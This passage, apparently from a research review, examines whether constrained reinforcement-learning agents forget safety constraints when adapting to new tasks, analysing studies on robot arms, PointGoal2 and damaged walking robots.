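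Cao and colleagues found a clearer link between safe data and violations. When they trained their agent only on safe recordings of PointGoal2, its world model predicted zero cost in every state. The agent ignored the hazards and got high reward but also high cost. Adding recordings of random behaviour reduced the cost. Their method does not raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, which probably explains why their agent ignored hazards while the circling-ball agent became overly cautious.

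The same thing could happen to a constrained agent during a sequence of tasks. If the new task lacks the old hazards, the agent incurs no cost while training on it, and its cost estimates will drift towards zero everywhere. When the hazards return, CPO and PPO-Lag will still measure the true cost of each episode, including any excess over the limit. But they use the cost estimates to determine which actions were responsible, so they may at first discourage the wrong ones. Neither study tested this, since neither removed a hazard and later brought it back.

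### Adapting a robot arm to one target at a time

The robot-arm experiment by Josifovski and colleagues comes closer to a test of forgetting, because they re-tested the arm on targets other than the one it had just practised, both in simulation and on a real robot. The arm began to hit its joint limits when it adapted for reward alone, but became safer overall under a cost limit. The way the researchers defined reward and cost may explain much of this contrast. At each step the arm loses reward equal to its distance $d_t$ from the target. Reaching a joint limit ends the episode, so the arm loses nothing more. The cost of ending the episode at step $t$ is

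$$c_t=d_t\,(T-t),$$

where $T$ is the full length of 100 steps. This is exactly the loss the arm would have suffered by staying at the same distance until the end. An arm that is far from its target can therefore gain reward by running into a joint limit, and the cost cancels the gain. Without the cost, training may have actively encouraged violations, so their increase does not prove that the arm forgot how to avoid them.

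The algorithm also kept accounting for cost when the arm was already safe. It only reduces cost when cost is above a band around the limit, and only increases reward when cost is below the band. Within the band, it does both and removes the parts of the two updates that conflict. During the first stage, the limit was 0.12 and the band extended 0.03 to either side. During adaptation, the limit fell to 0.012. If the band stayed the same width, cost would have had to fall below −0.018 for the algorithm to ignore it. That is impossible, so every update would have accounted for cost. With PPO-Lag, by contrast, the penalty can fall to zero during a safe period.

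EWC protected the weights of the policy but not those of the networks that estimate reward and cost, so these networks could specialise in the current target. This probably mattered little here, because every target had the same joint limits and each adaptation period was short. If the hazards had differed between targets, the cost estimates for earlier targets could have become outdated while the policy stayed largely intact.

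### Which changes went with more violations

Removing the cost signal is the best-supported explanation for why agents lose constraint satisfaction on new tasks. Josifovski and colleagues trained the same robot arm on the same targets with and without a cost limit, and violations rose only without it, although some violations increased the reward in their setup. The HazardWorld results suggest the same explanation, but the agents compared there also differed in design.

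When cost was still penalised, denser hazards raised violations less than might be expected. Violations rose only slightly and temporarily for the agent that moved to PointGoal2. The real arm hit new obstacles in about half of its first tests, but its collision rate with familiar obstacles is unknown.

These transfer studies provide almost no evidence that separates the effect of changed dynamics from the difficulty of the new task. Coursey and colleagues' experiments with damaged walking robots remain the better evidence, because violations rose after switches even though the speed limit stayed the same. A test with a smaller change, such as the 25% increase in friction, would be easier to interpret if the researchers restored the original friction afterwards and counted the robot's falls before it could relearn.
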